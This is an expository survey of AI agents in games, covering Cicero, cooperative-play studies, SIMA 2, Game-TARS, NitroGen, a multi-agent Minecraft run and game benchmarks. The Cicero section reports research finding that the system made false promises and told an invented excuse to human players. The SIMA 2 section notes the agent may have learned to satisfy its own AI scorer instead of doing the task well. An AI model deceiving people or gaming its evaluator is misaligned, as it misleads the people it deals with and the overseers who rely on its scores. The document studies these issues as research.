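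Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league with five-minute turns. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. No in-game message suggested that anyone suspected they were talking to a program.

Meta's researchers presented Cicero as largely honest. They trained its messages to match the moves it was planning at the time, partly because players who lie lose the trust they need later. In this view, when Cicero attacked someone it had promised to help, it had changed its plan after making the promise.

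Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023), using Cicero's game records. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea at England's expense. It then promised England protection there and told Germany that England believed it. In another, when a player asked where it had been during a technical failure, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

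The example with England is hard to explain as a change of plan because the agreement with Germany came before the promise. Cicero's design also allowed such behaviour, since matching messages to the next planned moves does not guarantee that promises about later turns are true, and a filter that removes damaging messages will tend to hide an attack from its victim. The remaining dispute is partly about what "deception" means. The records contain deception if the word means systematically causing false beliefs that help one side, but they are not enough to establish it if the word requires an intention to mislead. Either way, the rules of Diplomacy allow lying, and human players do it all the time.

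Lying does not seem to have been the main reason Cicero won. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen further games between people and Cicero. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people through its moves but was worse than people at deceiving and persuading.

### When people prefer the other teammate

A shared score does not show whether a person would want to play with the same partner again. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with the other-play program and three with SmartBot, which uses hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The participants did not know which was which.

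Scores with SmartBot and the other-play program did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better Hanabi player. The three participants who reached 24 points with the other-play program all strongly preferred SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with the other-play program and only 35 with SmartBot.

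Experienced players disliked the other-play program most. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner. One participant complained about how the program handled hints, saying, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some people found playing with the program undemanding because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

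That study compared only two programs, so it could not show whether people dislike learned partners in general. The same group's follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), tested eight programs with 241 people, who each played four games with one program and four with another. Programs trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. The first level of this method learns to act only on what the cards and hints literally reveal, without reading any convention into its partner's actions. Each later level assumes that its partner plays like the level before it. People can therefore prefer a learned partner if its behaviour makes sense without knowledge of any private conventions.

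The team's score correlated only weakly with how people rated their partner (0.35, or 0.20 without a program that played at random). Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more. When people pressed a button to mark a program's play as questionable, 43% of those plays involved a card that the program had enough information to identify as unplayable. Siu and colleagues also calculate that if a program throws away known playable cards one percentage point more often, its rating falls by 9 points out of 35. But apart from the random player, the programs differed by only half a percentage point in how often they did this, so the figure is an extrapolation from a handful of programs.

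Researchers are still working out how to measure such opinions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for this, using data from 409 people. Of these, 94 played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based program and a program that learned to play.

### Training in many kitchens

In 2019 Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one program had to learn many Overcooked kitchens, because private habits tied to a single layout would no longer help. Jha and colleagues tested this on a large scale in 2025, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They trained a program on kitchens from this generator by ordinary self-play, with no varied partners and no human data. They call the method cross-environment cooperation.

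They compared it with fictitious co-play and with E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains a network to predict them. All the methods had the same amount of training, but these two were trained in a single kitchen, and both scored zero in 100 new kitchens. A program trained in only one kitchen can learn to walk to the third square from the left and press a button without learning that this fetches an onion.

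Eighty people then played in two of the hardest standard kitchens. The program trained across many kitchens had never seen these two, while the other programs had trained in them. With human partners, it still scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. People rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues think it lost points because it stepped aside and went along with people's plans even when the plans were poor. Extra practice in one kitchen made the program better there but worse in new ones.

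This overturns the broad claim that self-play cannot produce a good partner for strangers. The narrower finding from 2019 still holds, because self-play in a single kitchen did badly again, and the method that scored highest with people was designed to handle unpredictable partners. The new result also involves an easy kind of coordination, since both players see everything, the recipe never changes, and stepping out of someone's way helps in almost any kitchen. Many of the conventions in Hanabi and Diplomacy are arbitrary, and changing the map would not reveal which ones people use. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that a program that learned to communicate from scratch through self-play would almost certainly not learn English.

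### Partners that start with language

Pretrained language models can already use English and draw on much of what people have written about games. They also let partners agree on a plan during play instead of guessing it. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) added a chat window and speech to Overcooked, so a person could tell the program what to do next and get an answer. People can talk with Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 in a similar way while playing commercial games.

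Further training by self-play could bring back the old problem of private conventions. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by having it play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a reduced form of Hanabi against or with itself. The model improved by 22.9% on a harder form of Hanabi that it had not practised, and several copies working together got better at mathematics and science questions. But its Hanabi partner was always another copy of itself, as in the test on which SAD scored 23.97. A model can do well on that test with either human or private conventions, and only games with strangers would show which it had learned.

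## General agents built on pretrained models

DQN started each game with no knowledge of it and explored by pressing buttons at random, so it never found the key in Montezuma's Revenge. A person playing the same game recognises the key, expects it to open something, and avoids the rolling skull without having to touch it first. Pretraining on text, images and video gives models much of this background knowledge, and researchers now use pretrained models as the starting point for general game agents.

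The saving can be enormous. With a single correct sequence of 20 actions and 18 choices at each step, random play would find the key about once in 10²⁵ attempts. If a pretrained model gives the correct action a probability of 80% at each step, the chance of success is

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

or about one attempt in 87. The agent could still take any of the 18 actions, but it rarely tries the implausible ones. AlphaGo's policy network narrowed its search in a similar way. That network learned from games of Go which moves were plausible, however, while a pretrained model's expectations come mostly from other material and have to carry over to the game.

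Researchers connect pretrained models to games in two main ways. Some agents watch the screen and press keys, as a person would. Others write short programs that control a character through a software library.

### SIMA 2 plays from the screen

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in 3D games. Each colour picture it receives is 1,280 by 720 pixels, or about 2.8 million numbers, nearly a hundred times as many as in DQN's input. It uses 96 keys and a mouse, and the keys alone allow 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, combinations. The agent gets no hidden information from the game. The team simplified very little compared with the designers of the Atari programs.

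SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that writes its actions as text, which software turns into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write down its reasoning and talk to the user. When a user told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red one and walked there.

Without further training, Gemini could hardly play at all. Its general knowledge, such as what an axe is for, does not cover how far to move the mouse to hit a tree. In the ten environments where SIMA 2 trained, seven commercial games and three research environments, the small, fast Flash-Lite version of Gemini completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Pro version 7.0%, although the team had put considerable effort into the prompts.

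The model learned the missing skill mainly from recordings of people playing. In some sessions, one person watched and gave instructions while another played, so each instruction came before the actions it caused. The team split the recordings into short pieces with one instruction each and trained Flash-Lite to reproduce the players' actions. Gemini Pro added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of examples. The team then trained SIMA 2 by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. This training weakened some of the model's general ability. It scored about 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and about 20% lower on a science test.

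In the environments it had trained in, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. Those players had the same time limits as the agents, some as short as three seconds, and did better without the limits. SIMA 2 was still weak at combat. To hunt a deer in the survival game Valheim, a player has to creep up from downwind, strike quickly and often chase the animal, with no time to deliberate.

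For harder tasks, the team used Gemini Pro to direct SIMA 2. At regular intervals, the larger model processes the recent video, writes a summary for its own later use, and gives SIMA 2 the next instruction. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

### What "unseen" meant

The team also tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, and Minecraft, neither of which was in its gameplay training. The Minecraft test had 50 kinds of task, each with 15 starting points. SIMA 1 completed tasks of only two kinds, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points above SIMA 1's.

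For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA, and gave them written instructions on the rules and controls. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The 19% is not comparable to SIMA 2's 26 out of 50, which counts the kinds of task in which SIMA 2 had any success, not how often it succeeded. The team concludes only that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person new to these games.

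People also perform worst on their first attempt. The team found that after two or three tasks, the beginners had learned the rules and the layout and no longer counted as beginners. SIMA 2 has less opportunity to learn this way because it needs a short memory to respond quickly.

SIMA 2 did not train on Minecraft gameplay, and Google DeepMind's announcement of the agent, *SIMA 2* (2025), describes Minecraft as a game the agent "has never seen before". But the internet has a great deal of material about Minecraft, and the SIMA Team chose the game partly to test how far the agent could rely on Gemini's existing knowledge of it. ASKA is a better test of novelty because it is so recent, but it involves gathering, crafting and building, much like the games SIMA 2 had trained on.

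The Gunk, an adventure game about cleaning up a planet with a suction tool, is less similar. A person guided SIMA 2 through the game's first 15 to 20 minutes with a series of instructions. The agent saw the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and worked out that it had to hold down the left mouse button. Games include such hints for human beginners, and an agent that can read, unlike DQN, can use them too.

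### Learning a new game without human recordings

SIMA 2 can also train itself in a new game. One Gemini model uses the current situation to set a task that the agent could probably manage. SIMA 2 tries it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The process needs neither a score from the game nor recordings of people playing it.

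On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, SIMA 2 at first passed fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of training it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. But the same Gemini model supplied the rewards and scored this comparison, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to produce behavior that this model scores highly. The team had adjusted the scoring to agree with human preferences, but only on a small set of videos.

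In a separate test that did not depend on Gemini's scores, the team let SIMA 2 practise on tasks that Gemini invented, then had a person instruct it through a new game of ASKA. The practised agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. That is modest for a human player, but the agent had learned the necessary skills in ASKA entirely from its own attempts.

### Game-TARS and the cost of thinking

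ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, trained an agent on many more games. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports training on more than 20,000 hours of play from over 500 games, along with ordinary text and image data and recordings of other computer work. The agent moves the mouse, clicks, and presses keys at intervals of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

At that speed, more than 90% of the recorded actions simply repeat the one before, for example because the player is holding down a key to walk. A model that always copies the last action will predict most of the recording correctly and still be useless. ByteDance's researchers therefore reduced the weight of repeated actions in training:

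$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \omega_t \log P(a_t \mid H_t), \qquad \omega_t = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k_t - 1}$$

H is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and k is the number of steps the current action has lasted, including this one. The first step of a key press has a weight of 1, the second ½ and the third ¼, so the weights add up to less than 2 however long the player holds the key. In one comparison, this weighting lowered the model's accuracy over all recorded actions from 59% to 47%, but raised it from 12% to 39% on steps where the action changed. Success in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%.

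The researchers also randomly reassigned the keys in some of the recordings and gave the model a description of the new controls. "Move forward" might be X instead of W, so the model had to use the description. Other-play shuffles the colours in Hanabi for a similar reason.

The table compares the smaller version of Game-TARS with the best earlier agent for each type of Minecraft task.

| Type of task | Game-TARS | Best earlier agent |
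|---|---|---|
| Exploring and handling objects | 72% | 42% |
| Crafting and using menus | 55% | 37% |
| Combat | 66% | 32% |

The starting worlds were new to the agent, but its training had included a great deal of Minecraft, so a further experiment is more informative about transfer between games. Adding 200 billion tokens (small units of text or image data) from other games to the training raised the success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding other kinds of data raised it to 72%. Training on one game can therefore help in another. DQN could not show this because it trained a separate network for each game.

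The researchers tested Game-TARS on four simple browser games outside its training set. They compared its best result from at least five attempts with the best result among at least four people new to the games. Game-TARS did better than the people at a jumping game and a flying game. But the games paused while the agent computed each move, whereas speed was much of the challenge for a human player.

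Pausing the game hides the time a model spends reasoning, which would matter in a live match. The researchers compared a model that never reasoned in words, one that reasoned at every step, and one that had learned to reason only at important moments. The last column gives the average number of tokens each model produced per step.

| Reasoning | Minecraft success | Doom score | Time in a racing game | 2048 score | Tokens |
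|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 s | 445 | 22 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 s | 986 | 68 |
| At important moments | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 s | 924 | 37 |

Constant reasoning more than doubled the model's score in 2048, a number puzzle that rewards planning, but cut its score almost in half in the shooter Doom. The Doom score fell partly because the model sometimes wrongly concluded that it had already reached its goal and stopped acting. A multiplayer strategy game can demand careful planning and quick reactions within the same minute, so an agent must also judge when it has time to reason.

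Memory is another limit. Game-TARS keeps recent images in full but only its written reasoning from earlier steps. This extends its memory to more than 2,000 steps, or roughly two to three minutes of play at its usual speed.

### NitroGen and videos that show the controller

Hiring people to record games is expensive. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used a cheaper source, public videos whose creators display a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen. Pressed buttons light up, so the video shows both the game and the player's actions. The researchers trained a network to read the buttons from these pictures, and it identified them correctly 96% of the time in a test on six games. They collected 71,000 hours of video and removed the stretches in which players did little, which left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also covered the gamepad in the training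 images so that the agent could not read the button presses from it.

NitroGen, the resulting agent, takes a single 256-by-256-pixel picture and produces the next 16 gamepad actions. DQN needed four pictures to tell which way a ball was moving, but Magne and colleagues found no benefit from adding earlier pictures to NitroGen's input. They suggest that in action games the current picture usually contains enough information to choose a sensible action. NitroGen has no memory beyond this picture, and it cannot follow instructions or plan ahead. During the tests, the game was paused while NitroGen computed its actions.

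To measure transfer, the researchers left one game out of the pretraining. They then trained NitroGen on 30 hours of that game and compared it with an identical network trained only on those 30 hours. In a 3D action game, NitroGen's success rate was 52% higher in combat and 25% higher in navigation. These are relative gains, so a 52% gain would raise a success rate of 40% to about 61%. On tasks that depended on rules specific to the game, the gain was only 5%.

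The three projects used "unseen" in different senses.

| | SIMA 2 | Game-TARS | NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Screen and instructions | Screen and instructions | One small picture |
| Controls | Keyboard and mouse | Keyboard and mouse | Gamepad |
| Gameplay data | Recordings from ten environments | Over 20,000 hours, over 500 games | 40,000 hours, over 1,000 games |
| Meaning of "unseen" | No gameplay training on the game, though Gemini may have read about it | No training on the game, but an explanation of its rules and controls | Missing from pretraining, then up to 52% better after 30 hours of training on it |

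None of these tests put the agent in a match against human players.

### Groktimus plays Diablo IV with people

On 1 December 2026, Tesla and SpaceX broadcast the agent Groktimus playing the action game Diablo IV for three hours in a live session with other people. Imperatrice (2026), in *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*, reports that it played in real time from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse.

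The technology writer henry (2026) reports in *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* that Groktimus controlled a level-41 character on the Hard setting, teamed up with three human players and completed a quest. A fast network reacts to the last five seconds of video, while a larger Grok model plans. This resembles the division of labour between SIMA 2 and Gemini Pro. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the agent uses the same technology as Tesla's driving system and its Optimus robot.

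A broadcast is weaker evidence than a controlled test. An on-screen display showed key presses reaching the game, but, as some viewers objected, this did not prove that the model had produced them. Others suspected that a person had briefly taken over. 함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, also notes calls for technical verification. Even if Groktimus made every move itself, its three teammates may have done most of the work, and the stream included no comparison with the same three people playing without it. If the demonstration was genuine, it showed an agent keeping up with an action game that never paused, something neither NitroGen nor Game-TARS did in their tests on new games.

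### How code replaces key presses

The other design has agents write programs, which avoids most of the problems of fast control. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, Google DeepMind, October 2026) reports that four agents working together this way defeated the Ender Dragon, the single goal they had been given. They started with nothing in a randomly generated world and succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

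Each agent was a copy of Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, set up as it would be for software work. It controlled its character by writing programs that used Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. A program could make the character walk to a certain place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, while the library worked out the route and carried out the individual movements. When the program ended, the agent received its position, health and inventory as text, or an error message, and wrote the next program.

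The typical program ran for 33.5 seconds, during which Game-TARS would make between 335 and 670 decisions. Over 27 hours of play, each Minecraft agent wrote only about 700 programs, while DQN's rate of 15 decisions a second would require about 1.5 million steps. Treating each program as one step shortens the horizon, so plans that would be far too long as sequences of key presses become manageable.

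In one respect, code makes the problem bigger, because Atari offers 18 actions while the number of possible programs is unlimited, and nearly all of them would do nothing useful. An agent that typed at random would never get its character to move. Code therefore simplifies the problem only when the agent uses a pretrained model that can already write sensible programs. The model also needs knowledge of the game to choose what to program. Beating Minecraft takes thirteen major steps in sequence, including a portal to an underworld called the Nether, where players collect materials that later lead them to the dragon. Gemini had learned this sequence from its training data, so it did not have to discover it by trial and error, as DQN would have.

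The agents could also use calculation where a human player would rely on judgement. The dragon lives in another dimension, and the entrance is in an underground stronghold. An item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it. One agent threw two from different places and recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds. If the throws started at points P₁ and P₂ and went in directions u₁ and u₂, the stronghold lies where the two lines cross:

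$$P_1 + t_1 u_1 = P_2 + t_2 u_2$$

The agent's program solved this for t₁ and t₂. The answer was a point 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the actual entrance.

### Learning without changing the network

Gemini's weights did not change during the run. The agents improved by keeping notes and reusable code. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about an error in the library's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. All four agents later used the correction, in a total of 655 programs.

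Faldor and colleagues left the agents to divide the work through the game's chat, and each soon specialised in a task such as gathering food or making tools. When one agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, it and a teammate each told a third agent exactly where the items were and when they would disappear. The third agent recovered them with two and a half minutes to spare. The teamwork was impressive, but all four players were copies of one model, so the run did not test cooperation with strangers.

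The notes did not always help quickly. The agents fought the dragon for nearly 14 hours, and it killed them 69 times. Crystals on top of ten tall pillars kept restoring its health. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed this out and suggested climbing stacks of dirt to destroy the crystals. Experienced players know about the crystals, and Gemini's training data probably mentioned them many times, yet the agents spent hours on the dragon before acting on that knowledge.

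### What the Minecraft run left out

The researchers wrote no instructions on how to play and no Minecraft tools of their own, but the agents had substantial help from Mineflayer. It gave them the exact positions of blocks and creatures, including blocks behind solid rock, and its route planner guided them around obstacles. They could also read the dragon's internal state. OpenAI Five, too, received numbers instead of pictures, but it could not see through walls. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder".

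The game was set to Easy, where monsters do less damage and hunger cannot kill a player. Each agent averaged about one death every eleven minutes. That rate is tolerable in Minecraft, because a dead player returns to the starting point or a bed and can often recover lost items, but in a competitive match each death would help the other side.

No human players took part, and no rival team tried to reach the dragon first or steal the agents' equipment. Each character had a program running only about 40% of the time and otherwise waited while its agent read results, thought and wrote more code. A human opponent would quickly learn to attack during those pauses.

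The result also comes from one run, so it does not show how often the method would work. For a rough comparison, the median time people report for finishing Minecraft's main story is 45 hours. The four agents took less elapsed time but used about 109 player-hours in total. Their model use up to the win cost about $520 at public list prices.

Two hobby projects had recently reported killing the dragon too. In September 2026, a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed it on Normal difficulty, using 37 ready-made tools for actions in the game. The other project used a fixed world and a game setting that removed ordinary monsters. The three results are hard to rank because each harness, the software that connects a model to the game, handled a different share of the work.

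### Where the old constraints went

Pretrained models seem to remove constraints that earlier systems needed. SIMA 2 plays all its games with one set of weights, using the ordinary screen and controls. It transferred skills to ASKA, a game that looked different and had different menus, whereas A3C failed at Breakout when researchers moved the paddle a few pixels. The Minecraft agents pursued a goal for more than a day without intermediate rewards like those OpenAI Five's designers wrote by hand.

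The counterargument is that designers have moved the constraints into the training data and the harness. The table shows where some of them are now.

| | OpenAI Five and AlphaStar | SIMA 2 | Minecraft agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Numbers from the game | The screen | Text from a library, including hidden blocks |
| Controls | Direct commands, some scripts | Keyboard and mouse | Programs with automatic route planning |
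| Human knowledge | Item statistics, or 971,000 recorded games | Gemini's pretraining and recordings of other games | Gemini's pretraining, including much about Minecraft |
| Longest test | A full match | Mostly short tasks, up to an hour in ASKA | 27 hours |
| Opponents | Strong human players | No human opponents | Monsters controlled by the game |

Pretrained models reduce the need for human data but do not remove it. AlphaStar needed recordings of the game it was going to play, while SIMA 2 completed some tasks in ASKA without any such recordings and then improved through practice. Gameplay data was still essential, as unadapted Gemini models scored only 3.2% and 7.0%. These figures are from 2025, and newer models may do better. NitroGen's results suggest that the skills that transfer are mostly those common to many games, such as moving and fighting. Its gain on special rules was only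 5%, which is a concern for multiplayer games because they often depend on such rules.

The details of the harness can matter as much as the choice of model, but they are harder to check than a restriction on the game's content. Anyone can see from a list of 17 heroes what the designers left out of Dota 2. It takes more work to find out that a game paused for every decision or that a library gave the agent the position of ore behind a wall. SIMA 2 used the human interface but struggled with long tasks, while the Minecraft agents completed a very long task without that interface. Nobody has yet shown an agent completing long tasks through the human interface in a competitive multiplayer game.

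Pretrained knowledge saves time because the agent rarely considers actions that seem implausible, but human opponents can learn which actions those are and exploit them. They did this with KataGo, whose training had not prepared it well to defend against rings of stones. A game update creates a similar problem, because guides written for the old version may still influence which actions the model considers. Playing against Minecraft monsters for 27 hours reveals very little about either problem, since the monsters do not learn their opponents' weaknesses.

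## How to test a general player in a live multiplayer game

If a general agent beats human players, it may have won because it had better information, faster reactions or far more practice. Six conditions would help to rule out these explanations.

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The agent has the same screen and controls as a person, and the game never pauses | Hidden facts, orders to units outside the view, unlimited time to think |
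| Its reactions and rate of action stay within human limits | Wins through speed alone |
| The testers state how much practice it had | Presenting years of simulated play as quick learning |
| The game or the version is new to it | Memorised maps and strategies copied from guides |
| The match uses the full rules | A choice of characters or maps that suits the agent |
| The same people play it many times and know what it is | Wins that depend on surprise |

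### Why the conditions are hard to meet

A limit on how fast the AI acts has to cover short bursts as well as the average, as AlphaStar's did on the StarCraft II ladder. Accuracy is harder to limit because people differ widely in how well they aim.

Testers can easily undercount an agent's practice when many copies of it play at once. A thousand copies playing for one day collect 24,000 hours, about as much as a person playing eight hours a day for eight years. Testers should report the total for all copies. They also cannot tell how much of a pretrained model's training data was about a game, so they need to include a game or version that nobody has written about yet.

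A new version of a game and a new game test different abilities. Luo and colleagues note that another game can change what the actions mean and what the player's goal is, so a policy that succeeds on new levels may not transfer to a new game. A simple test of adaptation in a live game would be to give the agent and its human opponents a major update on the same day.

AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games did not meet the last condition. Anonymity is still useful, because people who know they are playing a program may stop playing normally. A thorough test would therefore start with anonymous matches and then reveal which player is the agent, so that people can look for its weaknesses.

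It would also need many matches. If two teams are equally strong, a given team wins the first two games a quarter of the time. For n independent games and a win rate p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When the win rate p is near 50%, it takes about 385 games to reduce the margin of error to five percentage points. Even then, the average can hide a change in performance over time. Suppose an agent wins 90 games, its opponents discover how to beat it, and it loses the next ten. Its overall win rate is 90%, but it can no longer beat these opponents. Testers should therefore report results in the order the games took place.

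No published benchmark for general agents meets all six conditions. Three recent ones each meet some of them.

### AI GameStore

In *AI GAMESTORE* (2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues compared seven vision-language models with 106 people on 100 simple games. They began with popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. A language model rewrote each one as a short browser game, and the researchers played it and requested corrections until it worked. This took about half an hour per game, so they can keep adding new ones. They keep 90 of the 100 games private so developers cannot train models on them.

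Each person played ten games for two minutes each, without having seen these versions before. The models also had two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second. During each pause, a model received recent screenshots and its own notes, then chose its key presses for each 0.2-second step of the next second. It had plenty of time to think but could not react to anything that happened between pauses.

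To combine games with different scoring, the researchers set the median human score in each game at 100 and limited the models' scores to between 1 and 10,000:

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}\left(100 \times \frac{\text{model's score}}{\text{median human score}},\ 1,\ 10{,}000\right)$$

The best model's geometric mean score over all 100 games was 8.5% of the human level. The models took 15 to 20 times as long as people, according to the paper's text, or 12 to 18 times according to its chart.

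The models made almost no progress on 30% to 40% of the games and usually reached 10% to 30% of the human level on the rest, so the 8.5% does not describe a typical game. A model that scored 1 on 35 games and 27 on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 8.5 but an ordinary average of 18. If the lowest possible score were 0.1 instead of 1, and the model scored that on the 35 failed games, its geometric mean would fall to 3.8. The gap between models and people was large by any of these measures, but its size depends on how one counts complete failures.

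Slow reactions do not seem to explain most of the models' poor performance. The models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, which need little fast coordination, as on the whole set of games. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

The private games also resemble the originals they were rewritten from. People who watched clips rated the mechanics as 86% similar, so a model that had read about a popular game could recognise much of its copy. The researchers also chose games that people can play within a few minutes without much special knowledge, which excludes most competitive multiplayer games.

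### GameWorld

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Minecraft. The agent receives a screenshot and written rules, and has 100 actions to reach a target. A program reads the result from the game's internal data, so no other model has to judge it. If the agent loses all its lives, the game restarts and the agent continues with its remaining actions.

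The table shows the share of tasks completed and the average progress towards the target. The novice and expert scores each come from one postgraduate computer science student, so they are only a rough guide to human ability.

| Player | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Novice | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, choosing named actions | 21.2% | 41.9% |
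| Seed-1.8, using mouse and keyboard | 20.0% | 39.8% |

Named actions, where a model chooses "jump" and software presses the right key, made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 39.3% progress with named actions and 38.3% with a mouse and keyboard, while Seed-1.8 did slightly better with the mouse and keyboard. The models did relatively well at puzzles such as 2048 and at fast reactive games, and worse at basic timing and at open-ended games with several goals.

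Giving one Qwen model two earlier turns of history instead of none raised its progress from 30.0% to 30.6% with named actions but lowered it from 30.3% to 28.7% with a mouse and keyboard. Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with this model and found that its average progress typically varied by 0.5 to 0.7 points between runs, so the rise is too small to mean much, but the fall is more likely to be real. The longer history also increased the time per step from 5.5 to 8.6 seconds with named actions and from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds with a mouse and keyboard.

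The game normally pauses while the model thinks. Ouyang and colleagues also tested two Qwen models in a version that keeps running, and both completed slightly more tasks than in the paused version. They warn against comparing the two sets of scores because the running version allowed more playing time. In the paused version, 100 actions of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds amount to less than a minute of play. In the running version, the larger model took about six seconds per step, so 100 steps gave it about ten minutes, and its best progress at any point counted. The higher scores therefore don't show that the models coped well with time pressure. A real-time test needs a limit on time as well as on actions, especially since a six-second delay would usually lose a match against people.

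### ARC-AGI-3

AI GameStore and GameWorld tested models such as GPT-5.2, which several newer generations have since replaced. Scores on a third benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, show how quickly such results can become outdated.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 for the organisers' own evaluations, and 55 kept private for a competition.

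The score measures how many actions the agent needs compared with people playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes the score for a completed level, which amounts to

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where h is the human number of actions and a the agent's. If people need 40 actions and the agent needs 80, it scores 25%. The score for a whole game is a weighted average of its levels, in which later levels count for more, and it cannot exceed 100%. An agent that tries everything at random therefore scores badly even if it eventually solves the puzzle.

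The organisation behind the benchmark publishes the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of GPT-6's high score came from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The other uses OpenAI's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long conversations.

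| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, the same model scored 17.5% or 98% depending on what it could carry over from one turn to the next. ARC Prize believes that a truly general system should succeed in the standard harness, which also allows a uniform comparison between companies. But the second harness seems fair for a comparison with human players, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago and the harness gives the model no extra information about the game.

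With the memory features and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. That median is a demanding standard because it includes only those who finished the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. The best run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game. Human testers received about $13 per game plus a $5 bonus for each one they completed. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that such runs have no fixed computing limit, whereas programs in the offline competition have nine hours on one graphics processor.

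This is strong evidence that current models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game in few moves, which DQN could not do. The low scores from AI GameStore and GameWorld should therefore not be quoted as the present limit of AI. But the ARC-AGI-3 result does not show how much those scores have risen, because its games wait for the player and involve no continuous motion. ARC Prize also notes that the games' rules are deterministic and their goals fixed. In one game with guards, GPT-6 Astra, using a third harness that let it run code, wrote a program to predict where the patrols would go, but human guards would change their route once they noticed.

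### Which benchmarks include other players

| | AI GameStore | GameWorld | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Keyboard | Mouse and keyboard, or named actions | A small set of actions |
| Time to think | Pause every second | Pause at every step, plus a real-time version | Unlimited, turn-based |
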